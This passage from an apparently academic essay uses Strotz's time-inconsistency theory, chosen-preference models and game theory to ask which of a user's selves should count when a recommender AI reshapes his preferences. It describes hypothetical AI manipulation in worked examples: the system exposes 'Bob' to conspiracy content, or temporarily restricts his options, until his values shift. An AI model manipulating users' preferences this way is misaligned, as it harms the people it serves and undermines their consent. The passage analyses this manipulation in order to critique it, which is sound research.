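Economists studied conflicts between a person's present and future selves long before recommender systems existed. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considers someone who must spread a fixed stock of consumption over time, and who cares less about a pleasure the further away it is. Unless they discount future pleasures at a constant rate, the plan that is best today will generally stop being best as time passes, even if nothing unexpected happens.

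People who don't foresee that their preferences will change keep making plans and abandoning them. Those who do foresee it can bind themselves in advance, as Strotz did by taking his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though he lost interest by doing so. They can also choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, which Strotz calls consistent planning. The review *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) uses the term "intrapersonal equilibrium" for the plan of someone who correctly anticipates their future selves but cannot bind them.

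Suppose Bob can leave his service at the start of any period, and the company gives new users a gift that is worth 150 to them. How he fares by his original values depends on how well he foresees his own reactions:

- *A naive Bob* expects to leave after the first conspiracy theory, with $150 - 100 = 50$. He joins, but by the second period he no longer wants to leave, and he ends up with $150 - 500 = -350$.
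- *A sophisticated Bob who can't bind himself* knows he would stay, so he refuses the gift and gets 0.
- *A sophisticated Bob who can bind himself* arranges for a friend to close his account after two periods. The AI then has no reason to influence him, and he gets $150 + 20 = 170$.

By binding himself, Bob limits what his later self can do, but he also changes the AI's best response, so he never becomes the later self who would have objected. The people in Strotz's model couldn't get this second benefit from binding themselves.

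*Variance strikes back* (2025) combines conflicts between players with conflicts between each player's present and future selves. In an equilibrium, no player wants to deviate given what the others do, and none of that player's future selves wants to either. These selves disagree because of the objectives the players start with, whereas Bob's selves disagree because of the AI.

A person can also have conflicting preferences at a single moment. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users whose rational side decides whether to engage with an item and whose impulsive side decides for how long. For instance, someone at work may want calm music but listen for much longer to a favourite singer who distracts them. Users first commit to a policy, and an algorithm then responds to maximise engagement time.

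In a simple case of this model, the singer is worth 3 to the user each time and calm music is worth 4. The algorithm starts with the singer, whom most users want, but a single refusal reveals that this user is different. Refusing therefore means giving up 3 now to gain 1 at every later step. If the user discounts each step by a factor $\gamma$, this is worthwhile only when $\gamma$ is above 3/4, a planning horizon of about four steps. Less patient users end up serving the algorithm's objective even though they lead. Shirali finds that even a small costly signal, such as an extra click to show disapproval, can make the required horizon much shorter. The model shows how hard it can be to steer an algorithm even when the user's interests, $\theta$, stay fixed within each session.

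### Choosing one's own preferences

So far, Bob's preferences change because of what the AI shows him. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people partly choose the worldviews by which they judge their experiences. A person considering a new worldview judges its consequences partly by their current worldview, with weight $\lambda$, and partly by the new one. The paper calls the willingness to give weight to the new one "mindset flexibility".

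An AI can influence such a person just by limiting their options. Suppose Bob can't leave the service, can choose between his two worldviews each period, and has a $\lambda$ of 0.6. When both kinds of content are available, keeping his original values and watching ordinary content is worth 10 a period. Becoming a conspiracy theorist and watching conspiracy theories is worth $0.6 \times (-100) + 0.4 \times 100 = -20$, so he keeps his original values.

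Now suppose the service offers only conspiracy theories for five periods, then both kinds for ten. If Bob keeps his original values, he expects $5 \times (-100) + 10 \times 10 = -400$. If he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he won't want to change back, so he expects $15 \times (-20) = -300$. He therefore changes, and stays changed after the ordinary content returns. If the restriction lasted only three periods, he would do better to keep his original values, since he would expect −200 from keeping them and −260 from changing.

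Bernheim and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. In one version of their model, temporarily banning an option makes people permanently adopt the worldview that favours the alternative, if the ban lasts long enough. A temporary tax or subsidy has the same effect if it is large enough to determine what people do. Bob would have chosen his new values himself, knowing the consequences, but the AI would have made them the best choice available.

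People's preferences may also change without outside pressure. Bernheim and colleagues show that naive choosers, who expect to keep whatever worldview they adopt next, switch worldviews only a finite number of times. Each switch that changes their action leaves them more satisfied with their choice than they were before. A recommender's users could therefore become easier to satisfy even if the recommender did nothing to influence them.

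People may slow this process by choosing to become less flexible. In another version of the model, one worldview makes people happier whatever they do, and they gradually move towards it. If they can also choose how flexible to be, they make themselves as inflexible as possible whenever their next worldview still favours the original action. This resembles Bob's arrangement with his friend, except that it restricts how a person's later self will judge things rather than what that self can do.

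### Do games settle which preferences should count?

One could argue that the game settles the question the DR-MDP left open. The original Bob had a free choice and would have refused to let the AI influence him. The AI's commitment gives him what he would have agreed to, so his original preferences should count. This is a useful test of consent, and it rules out the excuse that Bob must have consented because he is happy now.

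But the original preferences prevail only because Bob has them when he makes the choice. Suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when he discovers the service. He will join if the AI plans to show him more conspiracy theories and leave if it commits to showing none. The same argument would then support the influenced preferences. The argument also counts against the trainer nudging Diana, who has the same payoffs as Bob, even though she would later be glad of the nudges. The game predicts the same outcome for both, so it can't explain why someone might want the AI to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana.

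Another approach is to look for an outcome that every self accepts. *A Time-Inconsistent Dynkin Game* (2021) studies two players who each decide when to stop, and it distinguishes two kinds of equilibrium. In a "soft" equilibrium, each player follows a plan that all of their selves will keep to. In a "sharp" equilibrium, each player follows the one among those plans that is best for every self. A sharp equilibrium would remove the need to choose between selves, but Bob's two selves rank the AI's policies in opposite orders, so no plan is best for both.

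Carroll and colleagues propose a weaker condition, that the AI's policy must score at least as high as inaction under every $\theta$ the person could have. In the five-period game, "inaction" could mean ordinary service or no service. If it means ordinary service, only ordinary service meets the condition, because the original Bob would object to anything else. If it means no service, even ordinary service fails, because the influenced Bob rates it at −500. The policies that meet the condition therefore depend on the choice of baseline, which the payoffs don't determine.

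Strotz reached a similar conclusion about people whose plans change over time. He described such a person as "an infinity of individuals", and argued that respecting the consumer's wishes has no clear meaning when those individuals disagree. He compared them to brothers who inherit an estate. Each year the eldest surviving brother decides how to divide that year's income, then dies, and the next eldest takes over. We can know which brother decides without knowing whether the division is fair.

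His practical suggestion was to let people make binding decisions about periods that begin a couple of years away. The Mr Smith of 1955 can judge fairly between the Mr Smiths of 1960 and 1970 because both are distant from him. This suits conflicts that arise from impatience, but it doesn't help Bob, because his original self is a party to the dispute however far ahead he decides. Asking Bob which self should count may not settle the matter either. *Constructive Alignment* describes evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them, so the way an AI asks could influence his answer.
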